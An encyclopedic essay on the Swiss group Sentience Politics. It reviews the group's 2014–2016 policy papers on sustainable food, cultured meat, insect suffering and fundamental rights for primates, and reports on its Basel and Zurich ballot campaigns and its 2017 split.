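# Sentience Politics' papers on cultured meat, primate rights and wild animal suffering

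## Sentience Politics and the papers it published

Sentience Politics is a Swiss organisation that promotes the interests of animals through politics. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity in the German-speaking part of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how limited time and money can do the most good. From 2014 to 2017 it was both a think tank that wrote papers with policy recommendations and a campaign group that put animal questions on local ballots. In spring 2016 it published papers on fundamental rights for primates and on cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering an animal). It also published shorter texts on the suffering of wild animals.

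Accounts of the founding differ. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics* and Sentience Politics' own website date it to 2014, while some reference works give 2013. The later date is better supported because the first ballot initiative and the first paper both date from spring 2014, though planning may well have started earlier. The EA Forum's *Sentience Politics* page, a short entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, names a different parent organisation, the German humanist Giordano Bruno Foundation.

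### Sentience, speciesism and the choice of causes

In those years Sentience Politics described itself as an "anti-speciesist political think-tank" with effective altruism as its guiding philosophy. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, which antispeciesists consider unjustified. They can still treat a pig and a person differently, since a pig has no use for a vote, but they object to giving the same pain less weight when a pig feels it.

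The *EA Newsletter* (2017) reported that at the end of 2016 the organisation urged other animal advocates to focus on antispeciesism rather than veganism. Vegan campaigners ask people to change what they eat, and most refuse. In a fundraising appeal for its primate initiative in Basel, Sentience Politics pointed out that citizens could vote yes without having to consider their own eating habits.

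Sentience Politics chose among possible campaigns using three criteria that effective altruists apply to problems of every kind. *Transparency*, its page for donors, defines them as scope (how much solving the problem would reduce animal suffering), tractability (how much progress additional resources would bring) and neglectedness (how many resources others already invest). An extra franc should achieve a lot when spent on a problem that scores well on all three. The results depend heavily on which animals count as sentient, because including fish or insects greatly changes a problem's scope.

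The organisation's main political tool was the popular initiative, a Swiss procedure that puts a proposed law or constitutional change to a vote if enough people sign it. Anyone entitled to vote may start an initiative, but the signatures must be collected within a legal time limit. The canton of Basel-Stadt requires 3,000 signatures. A parliament or council can respond with a counterproposal, which is usually milder, and the initiators may withdraw their own version in its favour. Initiatives appeal to small groups because, as Sentience Politics explains in *Projects*, they can start a debate across society without large financial resources.

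### Policy papers and web articles

Sentience Politics used "policy paper" to mean a referenced report with political or funding recommendations. The German versions are labelled "Positionspapier". The oldest policy paper, *Nachhaltige Ernährung* ("sustainable food"; Vollmer, Germann and Mannino, 2014), argues for a more plant-based Swiss diet. It was released in April 2014 and updated in June 2016, so it is sometimes mistaken for a 2016 paper.

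The primate paper, *Grundrechte für Primaten* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016), followed in April 2016 and ended with a concrete proposal for an initiative in Basel-Stadt. Its authors were Raffael Fasel; Charlotte Blattner, then a doctoral candidate in international and animal law at the University of Basel; Adriano Mannino, the organisation's president; and Tobias Baumann, its director of strategy. They produced an English version in May. *Fundamental rights for primates* (Fasel, Blattner and colleagues, 2016) was written for readers in any country and treated Switzerland as one case among several.

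*Cultured Meat* (Rorheim, Mannino et al., 2016), also published in May 2016, called for more research funding. Adrian Rorheim, a research associate, wrote it with Mannino, Baumann and Lucius Caviola, who was then EAF's executive director. They revised it in September.

*Reducing suffering among invertebrates such as insects* (Knutsson, 2016), also from that May, receives less attention than the other papers. It covers the animals for which the evidence of sentience is weakest. Simon Knutsson, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute, another EAF project, found the science inconclusive. Fruit flies have nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, and cockroaches given morphine tolerate heat for longer, which suggests that the drug dulls something like pain. But insects of several species keep walking on an injured limb, or keep eating while being eaten.

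Knutsson's case therefore rests on the number of animals involved. Producers may boil thousands of insects to make one piece of silk clothing, so even a small chance that insects suffer makes the possible harm very large. Hardly anyone else works on the problem, which strengthens the case because the cheapest remedies remain untried. The paper recommends that people stop using invertebrates for food, feed, silk and shellac, avoid them in research and teaching where possible, and control crop pests by the least painful methods. It also recommends that policy analysts count invertebrate suffering whether or not humans cause it.

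The difficulty is how far to take the multiplication. With enough individuals, almost any probability above zero gives an enormous amount of expected suffering, and almost any sacrifice begins to look reasonable. Knutsson acknowledges this difficulty. He thinks people should clearly make trivial sacrifices to guard against insect suffering, but he leaves open how much more they should sacrifice.

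It is uncertain whether these five documents are the whole series. Their numbering doesn't settle the question, because the food paper, both primate papers and the cultured meat paper are all number 1 in their preferred citations. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Our plans for 2017*, staff were then working on a paper about artificial intelligence and planned another on factory farming. In the same document, the foundation promised to revise the existing policy papers "to meet our new quality standards", which suggests that it did not consider them finished.

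The web articles were separate from the papers and lighter. In March 2017, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *My research on Sentience Politics & metablogging* (2017) announced two research summaries written for the organisation, one on how many wild animals there are and one on which invertebrate species feel pain. By then, researchers at Animal Charity Evaluators, an American group that rates animal charities, had spent about three weeks on a related project on animals' capacities for pain and pleasure and concluded that they were probably the wrong people for the job. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Looking Back at 2016 Prospective Goals* records that they handed the work to Sentience Politics. The texts on wild animal suffering were also web articles and, unlike the food and primate papers, did not serve a ballot campaign.

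### The sustainable food paper and the canteen votes

Vollmer and colleagues wrote for Swiss voters and politicians of all parties, and they put animals last among their reasons, after climate change, world hunger, food security and health. The food security argument is the most specific to Switzerland. According to official figures, the country produces about 60 percent of its own food. Vollmer and colleagues write that the share drops to 50 percent when imported animal feed is taken into account. Growing that feed takes some 250,000 hectares abroad, nearly as much as Switzerland's 270,000 hectares of arable land. The farmers' union wanted to raise self-sufficiency by growing more feed at home. Vollmer and colleagues argue that this could add at most 15 percent, so only a shift towards plants would make a large difference.

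Some of the environmental comparisons are rougher. The paper equates livestock, at 14.5 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions, with transport, at 15 percent. But the livestock figure, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, covers the whole supply chain, including feed, while transport figures usually cover only the fuel that vehicles burn. The 15,000 litres of water behind a kilogram of beef include rain that falls on pasture and fields, and using that rain matters little in a wet country. Livestock farming places a heavy burden on the environment by any measure, so more careful numbers would still have supported the paper's argument.

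In the section on animals, the authors rely on Swiss law. The constitution protects the dignity of animals, and they argue that an industry that kills 55 million land animals a year in Switzerland cannot respect it. They make the same argument about organic farms, noting that producers there also kill male chicks at hatching and usually separate calves from their mothers in the first week.

Even so, the demands are mild. The authors call their approach liberal because it improves the supply of plant-based food and forbids nothing. Canteens in schools, universities, public offices, prisons and the army would promote meat-free and vegan meals through staff training, labelling, presentation and pricing. At least half of the official examination menus for apprentice cooks would contain no meat, and at least one would be vegan. Public money would support makers of substitutes for animal products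 and further training for cooks, and the government would commission a study of what high meat consumption costs the economy.

The organisation took these demands to four Swiss cities, with uneven results. It began in Basel in the spring of 2014, but the vote did not take place until March 2018. Voters rejected the proposal by 40,689 to 19,948, a yes share of just under 33 percent, according to the cantonal government's certified result (Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, *Validierung der kantonalen Volksabstimmung vom 4. März 2018*, 2018). Support was 34 percent in the city and 24 percent in the neighbouring municipality of Riehen, calculated from the count by polling place (Kanton Basel-Stadt, *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 4. März 2018*, 2018).

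The organisation did better in Zurich and Lucerne. In November 2017 about 60 percent of Zurich's voters accepted a counterproposal from the municipal council, which added environmentally friendly food and public information about diet and climate to the city's basic rules. In Lucerne the organisation collected 1,000 signatures in 48 hours and later withdrew its initiative in favour of the council's counterproposal, which also won about 60 percent, according to Sentience Politics' *Sustainable food*. In Berne, politicians from several parties worked out a proposal with the organisation, and the city parliament adopted it in October 2016 without a popular vote.

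Sentience Politics describes the Basel defeat as a clear signal to restaurants and canteens, which is a generous reading, since Basel's voters rejected the organisation's own text two to one. Voters in Zurich and Lucerne approved versions that came from the councils and made a softened demand, based on the environment. The campaigns did change city policy, but none of these results shows that a majority had accepted the case about animals.

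### Animal advocacy among effective altruists in 2016

Animal causes received a modest share of donations from effective altruists in the German-speaking countries. From January to September 2016, EAF raised $586,400 for international organisations in the movement, of which $409,550 went to global poverty and $90,200 to animal causes. Larger sums came from funders in the United States. According to Sentience Institute, a research group that came out of Sentience Politics in 2017, the Open Philanthropy Project had by then given tens of millions of dollars to advocacy for farmed animals. Animal Charity Evaluators opened a research fund in 2016 and awarded eight grants worth $105,000 in its first year, including funding for research on cultured meat.

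Other groups were already working on the subjects of the papers. New Harvest, a non-profit, was supporting research on cultured meat, and the new Good Food Institute was helping companies in the field to get started. Animal Ethics, a charity, concentrated on wild animals. Effective altruists were also debating whether life in the wild holds more suffering than happiness. In December 2016 Michael Plant posted a long reply to the writer Brian Tomasik on the EA Forum (2016), under a title that called the case for net suffering unproven and unprovable. Sentience Politics added a link to the ballot, and few groups in the movement could turn a paper on the moral status of primates into a binding vote.

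The essay *Where I Am Donating in 2016* (2016) explains a donor's decision to give $20,000 to the Good Food Institute. The donor was "fairly optimistic" about how much good Sentience Politics would do but did not seriously consider donating to it. In the donor's judgement, Mercy for Animals, an American advocacy group, had stronger evidence and a better track record, and the Good Food Institute had a better chance of an unlikely but very large success. The essay mentions Sentience Politics' interest in factory farming, wild animals and the far future but does not discuss its policy papers.

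### The division of 2017

Sentience Politics grew fast in 2016. It held a two-day conference in Berlin in May with more than 300 participants, recruited some 200 young researchers into a volunteer-style network around its research agenda, and began to expand abroad in the second half of the year. EAF doubled its staff to about 25 full-time posts. Its management then changed, and the new leadership concluded that the foundation had grown without enough long-term planning. Early in 2017 it gave up the international expansion.

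In June 2017 EAF announced that it would divide the work. The political campaigns stayed with Sentience Politics, which became an independent association under Swiss law, led by Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass. Research on how to advocate effectively for animals went to the new Sentience Institute under Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese. EAF gave the institute a seed grant of $60,000 to cover its costs until the end of the year. EAF kept the wild animal research project, which Ozy Brennan and Persis Eskander continued.

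According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017*, the Swiss campaigns were separated from the research to give them a better chance of success. EAF was pleased with the outcome but less pleased with the process, which it described as strenuous for everyone and full of uncertainty. EAF stopped regarding itself as a think tank and expected few opportunities for further policy papers. The staff who had combined research with campaigning now worked for separate organisations.

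The political branch then ran its largest campaign, a national initiative to write a ban on factory farming into the Swiss constitution. Sentience Politics had wanted a national vote since its beginnings. It started collecting signatures in 2018 and helped to submit more than 100,000 in September 2019. The federal government favoured a counterproposal, but parliament decided against one, so only the initiative went to a vote. Voters rejected it on 25 September 2022, although more than a million people voted yes.

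## The 2016 paper on cultured meat

The 2014 food paper recommended that institutions serve less meat. In 2016, Rorheim and colleagues assumed that most people will keep eating it, so they proposed growing meat from cells instead. They asked governments, charities and donors to fund research to make this cheap.

### From a biopsy to a hamburger

The most advanced product at the time was a hamburger that the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented in London in August 2013. *Animal Product Alternatives*, an investigation by the American funder Open Philanthropy, describes how Post's team made it. They took a small sample of muscle from a cow with a biopsy needle and extracted the satellite cells, the stem cells of muscle. They put these in a culture medium, a liquid that contains sugars, amino acids, vitamins and signalling molecules that make cells divide. Once they had enough cells, they let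 them mature into muscle on a scaffold. The young muscle contracts against the scaffold, which makes it larger and richer in protein. The team then harvested about 20,000 tiny strands and made them into a patty. Tasters found it close to meat but missed the fat.

Ordinary cells divide only a limited number of times, so a producer has to keep taking new samples from animals. An established cell line avoids this because its cells divide indefinitely. Researchers had such stem cell lines for humans and mice but not yet for cows or chickens. Rorheim and colleagues write that with such a line, a single tissue sample could in theory meet demand forever.

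Large quantities also require a bioreactor, a tank that controls the temperature, the oxygen and the flow of medium. Post had grown meat only in vessels of about 5 litres and expected to need one of 25,000 litres. Everything has to stay sterile, since bacteria multiply faster than animal cells and can ruin a batch that takes a month to grow.

Without blood vessels, tissue grows only about half a millimetre thick before the cells at the bottom starve, so mince, unlike steak, was a realistic first product. The paper understates how much this limitation matters for animals. According to Open Philanthropy, mince made up 43 percent of American beef sales in 2014 but only 1 percent of chicken sales. Cultured mince would therefore have spared few chickens, which are by far the most numerous farmed land animals.

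### The case for paying for research

Rorheim and colleagues begin with the scale of farming, writing that farmers rear more than 60 billion animals a year in industrial conditions. Their source counts all land animals slaughtered for meat, including on small farms, so the industrial number is somewhat lower. Broiler chickens grow so fast that their legs give way, and farmers in Europe dock or castrate at least 80 percent of piglets without anaesthetic. Animal farming also breeds new diseases and resistant bacteria, and it wastes feed, since a cow turns less than 5 percent of the protein and energy it eats into edible meat.

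A worldwide move to vegetarian food would solve all this, but the authors don't expect one in our lifetimes. They cite a forecast that demand for meat will rise by 73 percent by 2050, and they doubt that plant-based substitutes can win over enough meat eaters. Cultured meat could win them over if it tasted the same as conventional meat and cost no more. They argue that the main obstacle is a lack of money. About five people in the world worked on cultured meat full time, and the only laboratory specialising in it was run by the non-profit New Harvest in Leiden.

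That last step is the weakest, because a field may have five researchers either because funders have overlooked it or because the people who looked saw no way forward. Open Philanthropy agreed that the field was neglected and estimated total funding at under $6 million over 15 years. But it judged competitive cultured meat "extremely challenging" and found no concrete path that seemed likely to lead there. Rorheim and colleagues infer from the same neglect that useful basic research would be relatively easy. Their count of researchers and much of their account of the field come from a conversation with Isha Datar, New Harvest's executive director, and Daan Luining. Datar knew the field as well as anyone but was also raising money for it.

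### Land, water and emissions

A life cycle analysis estimates the land, water and energy a product uses and the emissions it causes, from start to finish. Nobody had built a cultured meat factory in 2016, so analysts had to imagine one. The paper's main figures come from Tuomisto and Teixeira de Mattos (2011), in *Environmental impacts of cultured meat production*, who assumed that producers would feed the cells on an extract of cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight. They estimated that cultured meat would use 99 percent less land and 82 to 96 percent less water than conventional European meat, and emit 78 to 96 percent less greenhouse gas. They also expected it to take less energy than any meat except poultry. New Harvest paid for this research, according to its *Enviromental Impacts of Cultured Meat*. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but Rorheim and colleagues should have mentioned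 the funding because they recommend New Harvest to donors.

They also write that replacing all meat could reduce the EU's emissions "by two orders of magnitude", or to one hundredth. Their own range doesn't support this, since cuts of 78 to 96 percent reduce emissions by a factor of about 4.5 to 25. The phrase comes from Tuomisto and Roy (2013), who applied it to emissions from meat production, not to all EU emissions. Faunalytics' *Cultured Meat As An Ecological Solution* gives more exact figures, apparently from the same study. Greenhouse gas emissions would be 98.8 percent lower than those of current meat production, a saving equal to 43 percent of the EU's annual emissions. Even that would not halve the EU's total. The 43 percent figure is also surprisingly high, given that livestock causes 14.5 percent of emissions worldwide, and it may include the carbon that freed land could absorb.

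Rorheim and colleagues are stricter with results less favourable to cultured meat. Mattick, Landis and colleagues (2015), in *Anticipatory Life Cycle Analysis of In Vitro Biomass Cultivation*, expected cultured meat to need less land than livestock but more industrial energy. A factory needs machinery and power for work that a cow's body does itself, such as digesting food and keeping warm. Rorheim and colleagues call this analysis far from conclusive because it assumes technology that does not yet exist, but so does the 2011 study they rely on. The source they cite for the criticism dates from 2012, three years before the analysis appeared. They also report the analysis's energy result but leave out its climate result, which was that cultured meat would cause less warming than beef but more than pork or poultry. Conversable Economist's *tradeoffs of cultured meat production* (2016) included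 the climate result in the same month that the Sentience Politics paper was first released.

Later estimates disagree even more. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft modelled a large future factory and estimated that its meat would cause up to 92 percent less warming than beef, according to a press release that SynBioBeta reposted as *New studies further the case for cultivated meat over conventional meat*. According to CE Delft's *LCA of cultivated meat* (2022), cultured meat can match the carbon footprint of average chicken and pork only if more than 30 percent of the energy comes from sustainable sources. Klein reported in *Lab-grown meat could be 25 times worse for the climate than beef* (2023) that Derrick Risner and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, had found 4 to 25 times more warming than beef. They assumed that producers would purify the medium to pharmaceutical standards,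 which takes a lot of energy.

The estimated saving in land has held up well, but the saving in emissions depends on clean electricity and a growth medium that needs little purification. Rorheim and colleagues foresaw the need for clean electricity, writing that progress in renewable energy would determine whether the energy demand was a problem.

### What a kilogram costs

According to the paper, the cultured burger of 2013 cost €650,000 per kilogram. In June 2016, the only company then making cultured beef reported a cost of €36,200 per kilogram, an 18-fold fall in three years. A leading researcher had announced in late 2015 that existing technology could, under ideal conditions, reduce the cost to €60, a further 600-fold fall.

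These numbers don't show a trend, because a university team made the burger, a start-up made the beef of 2016, and nobody had made any meat for €60. The first figure, €650,000 per kilogram, is also probably too low. Open Philanthropy puts the cost of the whole burger at €250,000, so at that price per kilogram it would have weighed 385 grams, far more than a normal hamburger.

Open Philanthropy looked instead at what the medium would have to cost. It used a 2014 estimate by the researchers Van der Weele and Tramper, which works out to about 8 litres of medium per kilogram of meat. At a typical price of €50 per litre, the medium alone costs €391 per kilogram of meat. At €1 per litre, which they considered the lowest possible price, it still costs €8, while beef cost about €3.60 per kilogram to produce in 2008. Even a basic medium without the expensive signalling molecules cost $1 to $4 per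 litre in 2006. In 2008, the consultancy Exmoor estimated a competitive price of about €3.50 per kilogram, but it assumed that these molecules would cost nothing.

Expectations about timing differed accordingly. Post spoke of 7 to 10 years, but a tissue engineer consulted by Open Philanthropy thought even 10 to 15 years very unlikely without a breakthrough. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Good Food Institute* (2016), a review of a charity that supports companies in the field, reports that the institute expected competitive prices in about 10 years. The reviewers thought 20 to 50 years more realistic.

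Ten years later, the pessimists have been closer to right. Of 84 public predictions about cultured meat that had come due by the early 2020s, only 9 proved correct. According to SynBioBeta, CE Delft's model still projected that a large factory could reach $5.66 per kilogram by 2030, but no one has charged that price. In a 2020 analysis, the engineer David Humbird identified obstacles that more funding cannot simply remove. The cells grow slowly, their own waste inhibits them, and the bubbles that bring them oxygen also damage them. These problems limit how large a bioreactor can be and how many cells it can hold.

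### Cultured meat in 2026

Producers can nevertheless make far more cultured meat than they could in 2016. In October of that year, Uma Valeti, whose company Memphis Meats had supplied the paper's price of €36,200, flew to New York with one chicken nugget for two guests, including Bruce Friedrich, head of the Good Food Institute. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) guesses that this meal cost about $15,000. In March 2025, more than 60 people from Washington politics ate a five-course meal that included cultured meatballs and salmon.

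Memphis Meats is now called UPSIDE Foods. In November 2026 it began selling a second-generation chicken product to restaurants and canteens in California, after the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture cleared the product, according to Framtiden's *UPSIDE Foodsが米国で2度目の認可を得て培養鶏肉を発売、レストランや食堂での提供がスタート* (2026). Fox (2026) reports in *Cultivated chicken moves closer to mass production* that the company's capacity has risen sharply and its costs have fallen. In July 2024, Britain became the first European country to approve cultured meat for pet food.

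Elsewhere, political opposition has grown. Italy banned cultured meat in 2023, Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and Texas and several other states followed in 2025. Investors have also withdrawn, which The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) attributes to high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and difficulty scaling up production. Rorheim and colleagues expected regulators to be unprepared but did not foresee that legislators would ban the product.

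The companies' aims have become more modest too. In 33 recent interviews across 12 countries, people in and around the industry mostly described cultured meat as an addition to existing products. One said the world will need more protein than animals can supply, so cultured meat complements farming more than it replaces it. This is a serious change for the paper's argument, because cultured meat spares animals only if people eat it instead of farmed meat.

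### Four objections

Rorheim and colleagues answer four common objections, including that cultured meat is unnatural. They reply that surgery is good despite being unnatural, that natural disasters are bad, and that modern chicken sheds are hardly natural either. This reasoning is sound. But they also claim that cultured meat poses no greater health risk than ordinary meat, which they could not have known before regulators had examined a product. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still lists safety, halal compliance and consumer trust among the main hurdles. Cultured meat also loses some likely supporters because they prefer natural food. Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, found that people who value naturalness oppose animal farming more than others do, while earlier research had found them less interested in cultured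 meat.

Rorheim and colleagues concede only the objection about fetal bovine serum. Laboratories add this serum to the medium because it makes cells grow well. To obtain it, slaughterhouse workers kill a pregnant cow and drain the blood from the heart of the living fetus. Rorheim and colleagues accept only meat grown without animal ingredients, and they add that serum could never supply mass production anyway. Open Philanthropy's rough calculation supports this claim about supply. It estimates that 1,000 litres of medium with 10 percent serum yield about 193 kilograms of meat, so each kilogram takes half a litre of serum and probably at least one fetus. Prototype media without serum already existed, though they were expensive and worked less well. The problem proved solvable, and Singapore approved chicken grown without serum in 2023.

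Another worry is that cultured meat would not change attitudes to animals. If people stop eating animals only because something else is cheaper, they may start again when prices change. The authors answer that eating meat distorts moral judgement, because people who eat animals every day have a reason to think that animals matter little. Once they stop, they no longer have that reason. Other advocates made the same argument that year, and Animal Charity Evaluators repeated it cautiously.

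Harris tested something close to this for the Sentience Institute. In 2020, 1,502 Americans each read a short article on one of four topics: cultured meat, plant-based products that closely imitate meat, simpler plant-based food, or using phone data to prevent traffic jams. They then answered five questions, including whether they would support a ban on slaughterhouses. Those who had read about cultured meat or the close imitations opposed animal farming slightly less, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their speciesism and their views on animals' mental capacities did not change significantly. One possible reason for the weaker opposition is that readers thought technology would solve the problem without them.

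The paper's claim is about people who have stopped eating animals, so the experiment, which tested people who had read an article, does not refute it. But during the decades before cultured meat becomes cheap, most people can only read about it, and the effect on their attitudes seems to be slightly negative. An earlier experiment by Macdonald and Vivalt had a result in the same direction.

The authors say least about the objection that plant-based substitutes already exist. They note that these sell better in the West, but that people in China are replacing traditional plant proteins with meat. This shows that many people prefer meat to tofu, but not that they prefer it to a good imitation. The substitutes have a clear advantage over cultured meat in resource use, since CE Delft found that plant proteins have a carbon footprint 2.5 to 4 times lower. The authors' doubts about demand have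 held up better, as sales of plant-based meat rose by 46 percent between 2019 and 2020 but stopped growing the following year.

### Telling the public

Rorheim and colleagues also recommend raising public awareness of the benefits of cultured meat, so that customers are ready when products arrive. Their evidence was thin. In a small survey, the share of people willing to try cultured meat rose from 25 to 43 percent after they heard about its environmental benefits. In online polls, 7 out of 10 respondents wanted to try it, but such polls attract people who are already interested. The name also seemed to matter. The Good Food Institute found 20 to 25 percent higher acceptance for "clean meat" than for "cultured meat", and Animal Charity Evaluators got similar results in a follow-up study.

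Two recent British experiments compared messages about animal sentience with messages about health and safety. Among 870 cat and dog owners, the sentience message made cultured meat more acceptable, both as human food and as pet food. The effect was small, with the choice of message explaining about 1 percent of the variation in answers for human food (a partial eta squared of 0.011) and 1.7 percent for pet food. In a representative sample of 1,227 people, it explained only 0.5 percent for human food, and people without pets responded equally to both messages.

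Animal organisations can take some comfort from this, because many companies now avoid mentioning animals and talk about health and price. Together with Harris's result, though, it suggests that mentioning animals may help to sell cultured meat, but that discussing the product does little to help them.

### Where the paper wanted the money to go

The paper ends with advice to donors. Rorheim and colleagues begin with New Harvest and, based on what its own staff had told them, praise its clear strategy. They wanted universities to do the early research with public and charitable money, so that anyone could use the results, and New Harvest made grants for this kind of research.

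Perfect Day, which works on milk, and Clara Foods, which works on egg white, come next. New Harvest had helped to start both companies. They put animal genes into microbes, which then produce the proteins by fermentation, much as yeast makes beer. The product is much easier to make than meat because it contains no living tissue. Open Philanthropy also expected egg white to be substantially easier than meat. These two companies were the paper's best recommendation. Ice cream with Perfect Day's milk protein went on sale in the United States in 2019, and Clara Foods, now the EVERY Company, sells egg proteins to food manufacturers.

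The last recommendation is to support algae biofuels. The authors reasoned that cultured meat would need huge amounts of cheap nutrients, that algae could supply them, and that fuel companies were already learning to grow algae on a large scale. So many things had to go right for this to help animals that a donor who cared about them had little reason to choose it. Open Philanthropy saw the biofuel industry as a warning, because Amyris, which made fuel with yeast, had received $700 million in investment and still could not compete with petrol. ExxonMobil, the best-known backer of algae fuel, gave up its programme in 2023.

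The list omits the Good Food Institute, although it had opened in February 2016 and the paper cites its blog. Animal Charity Evaluators recommended the institute that November, partly because it also worked on plant-based products and so did not depend on a breakthrough in cell culture. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $1 million over two years, despite its doubts about cultured meat.

The paper seems to have had few readers outside the movement. Pablo Stafforini, a writer on effective altruism, lists the paper by Rorheim and colleagues in an online bibliography but misspells the first author's name. Other citations are hard to find.

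## The 2016 paper on fundamental rights for primates

Cultured meat would not change the legal status of animals. Fasel and colleagues wanted to change it, starting with the animals most closely related to humans. They argue that all non-human primates, including apes, monkeys and lemurs, should have the right to life and the right to bodily and mental integrity, two of the fundamental rights that constitutions guarantee to people.

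### From primate minds to rights

The paper's case begins with research on what primates can do and feel. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than take food when doing so would give another monkey an electric shock. Chimpanzees west of a certain river in West Africa crack nuts, while those to the east don't, despite having a similar supply, so nut-cracking seems to be a local tradition. Kanzi, a bonobo in Iowa, learned more than 400 symbols on a keyboard. Santino, a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo, hid stones to throw at visitors later.

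Most of the paper's striking examples come from great apes, but the proposed rights cover more than 300 species. The statement that primates recognise themselves in mirrors is much too general. In *Primatismus*, a critique from the University of Zurich, Renninger and Buch (2018) count positive results in only five species.

The evidence that primates feel pain includes their central nervous system, which is similar to ours, and their behavior: they learn to avoid harm and react less to injury when given painkillers. They can also become depressed after separation or neglect. Fasel and colleagues conclude that primates have an interest in bodily and mental integrity. They base primates' interest in living mainly on memory and foresight, because a primate that remembers its past and anticipates its future has a life that extends over time, and even a painless death cuts that life short.

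The authors then invoke the antispeciesist principle that equal interests deserve equal protection. Opponents usually cite abilities they consider special to humans, such as reason or complex language. The authors answer that babies and people with advanced dementia lack these abilities and still have rights. They add that a uniquely human ability would at most justify a right that protects that ability. For example, language may be a reason for a right to free speech, but it doesn't make a speaker's pain worse.

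This argument works better for pain than for death. If the interest in living depends on memory and foresight, some of the people the authors want to protect may lack it, as may many smaller primates. The German version adds that death deprives an animal of future good experiences. That reason applies to babies, but also to cows and chickens.

### Weighing interests and having rights

Swiss law already protects the dignity of animals, but it allows burdens that an overriding interest justifies. Before allowing an experiment, the cantonal authority compares the expected gain in knowledge with the animal's pain, harm and fear. If the gain is large enough, researchers may injure or kill the animal.

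A fundamental right means that some of these decisions no longer depend on weighing interests, because the right has a core that the state may never violate, however great the benefit. Outside the core, the state may restrict the right if it has a legal basis, serves a public interest or protects other people's rights, and acts proportionately. Someone could still kill an ape if that were the only way to save a child, but a researcher could not kill one for an experiment, even if many patients might benefit. The state would also have a duty to protect the holders of the right. The authors hope that the new status would make people take primates' interests more seriously.

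Fasel and colleagues use two Swiss cases to show why weighing harm to animals against knowledge gained is not enough. In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court stopped experiments on rhesus monkeys in Zurich because they were very unlikely to produce useful knowledge. But the court upheld the principle that enough knowledge can justify even the gravest harm. At the University of Fribourg, researchers implanted probes in the brains of two macaques and cut their spinal cords to paralyse a hand. For months the animals had to pick food out of hollows with that hand, and then the researchers killed them. A doctors' association for animal protection found no clear benefit from the experiment.

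The Zurich case supports the argument for rights because the court applied the law strictly and still allowed the monkeys' lives to be weighed against other interests. If the doctors were right about Fribourg, the commission there weighed those interests badly, and stricter commissions could correct that under the existing law.

The authors also overstate their official support. They write that two federal commissions found the law insufficient for "higher" animals, but the passage they quote only asks whether great apes, and possibly all primates, need special rules. In 2006 the same commissions recommended a ban on stressful experiments on great apes, but a majority of their members accepted such experiments on other primates after weighing the interests involved. The cantonal government's report on the initiative, Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Grundrechte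 für Primaten»* (2021), describes both positions.

### The clause for Basel-Stadt

Section 11 of the cantonal constitution lists fundamental rights. The initiative would have added to this list "the right of non-human primates to life and to bodily and mental integrity", in the English wording on Sentience Politics' campaign page.

Basel was an obvious place to try this because of its pharmaceutical industry. The authors counted about 300 primates in the canton. Almost 180 were in research, 71 percent of the Swiss total, and the rest lived in Basel Zoo. But as two courts later held, the clause would have directly bound only the canton, its municipalities and public bodies such as the university and the hospitals. None of these kept primates. The paper gives the impression that the clause would also directly bind the zoo, a private company, by explaining what it "must" do once the initiative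 passes.

### Objections and replies

Fasel and colleagues answer eight objections. Several rest on the idea that primates cannot hold rights because they can neither claim them nor fulfil duties. They reply that small children and coma patients cannot do these things either, yet still have rights, and that an ombudsperson could represent primates much as guardians represent people. Primates would also not receive all human rights, since they have no interest in freedom of religion, for example.

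Zoos could still keep primates if they did not harm them or kill them arbitrarily. This would have changed little in Basel. The zoo's director told Renninger and Buch that the zoo had killed 29 primates from 2015 to 2017, only three of them to control numbers and the rest for medical reasons.

The authors are less candid in their reply about medicine. They say they do not oppose biomedical research, but they would allow only experiments that place no burden on the animals. Researchers could observe primates but could hardly test a drug or surgical technique on them.

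The authors expect rights for animals to strengthen human rights, because rights based on suffering protect people who cannot reason. Some legal scholars fear that tying rights to capacities endangers these people. Blattner and Fasel (2021), in *The Swiss Primate Case*, acknowledge this criticism but do not pursue it. Glaser and Lehner (2019), in *AppGer BS VG.2018.1*, take seriously a related worry that granting animals weaker rights could make it easier to restrict those of humans. They think a separate clause for primates reduces this danger.

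Some people object to the proposal because they fear that dogs, cows and insects will be next to get rights, and others complain that it favours animals that resemble us. The authors reply that they chose primates for practical reasons and that any animal with the relevant interests needs rights too. In *The darker side of human rights for great apes*, MacCormack (2024) makes the second objection to Spanish plans to ban harmful experiments on great apes. If animals earn protection by resembling humans, other animals must first be shown to resemble us. The Basel paper's reply answers this in principle, but the campaign still relied heavily on how clever and humanlike primates are.

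### Why so few animals

Sentience Politics admitted that the number of primates was almost negligible compared with the number of animals on factory farms. Jonas_ (2016) wrote in *Political initiative*, an appeal to donors, that the organisation wanted €80,000 for the campaign. That is about €270 for every primate in the canton, which would be poor value if no other animals benefited.

The real aim was to set a precedent that would make it easier to demand rights for pigs, cows and chickens, and the appeal called the initiative a foot in the door. Even a defeat would make people talk about speciesism. The model was the Group for a Switzerland without an Army, whose initiative to abolish the army lost in 1989 with 35.6 percent in favour but influenced Swiss politics for years.

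For this strategy to work, voters had to find primates an easier case than farm animals, and success with primates had to help farm animals. These conditions are in tension. Primates looked easier because they resemble people and hardly anyone in Switzerland eats them, but neither is true of chickens, so a voter could support the clause for reasons that don't apply to farm animals.

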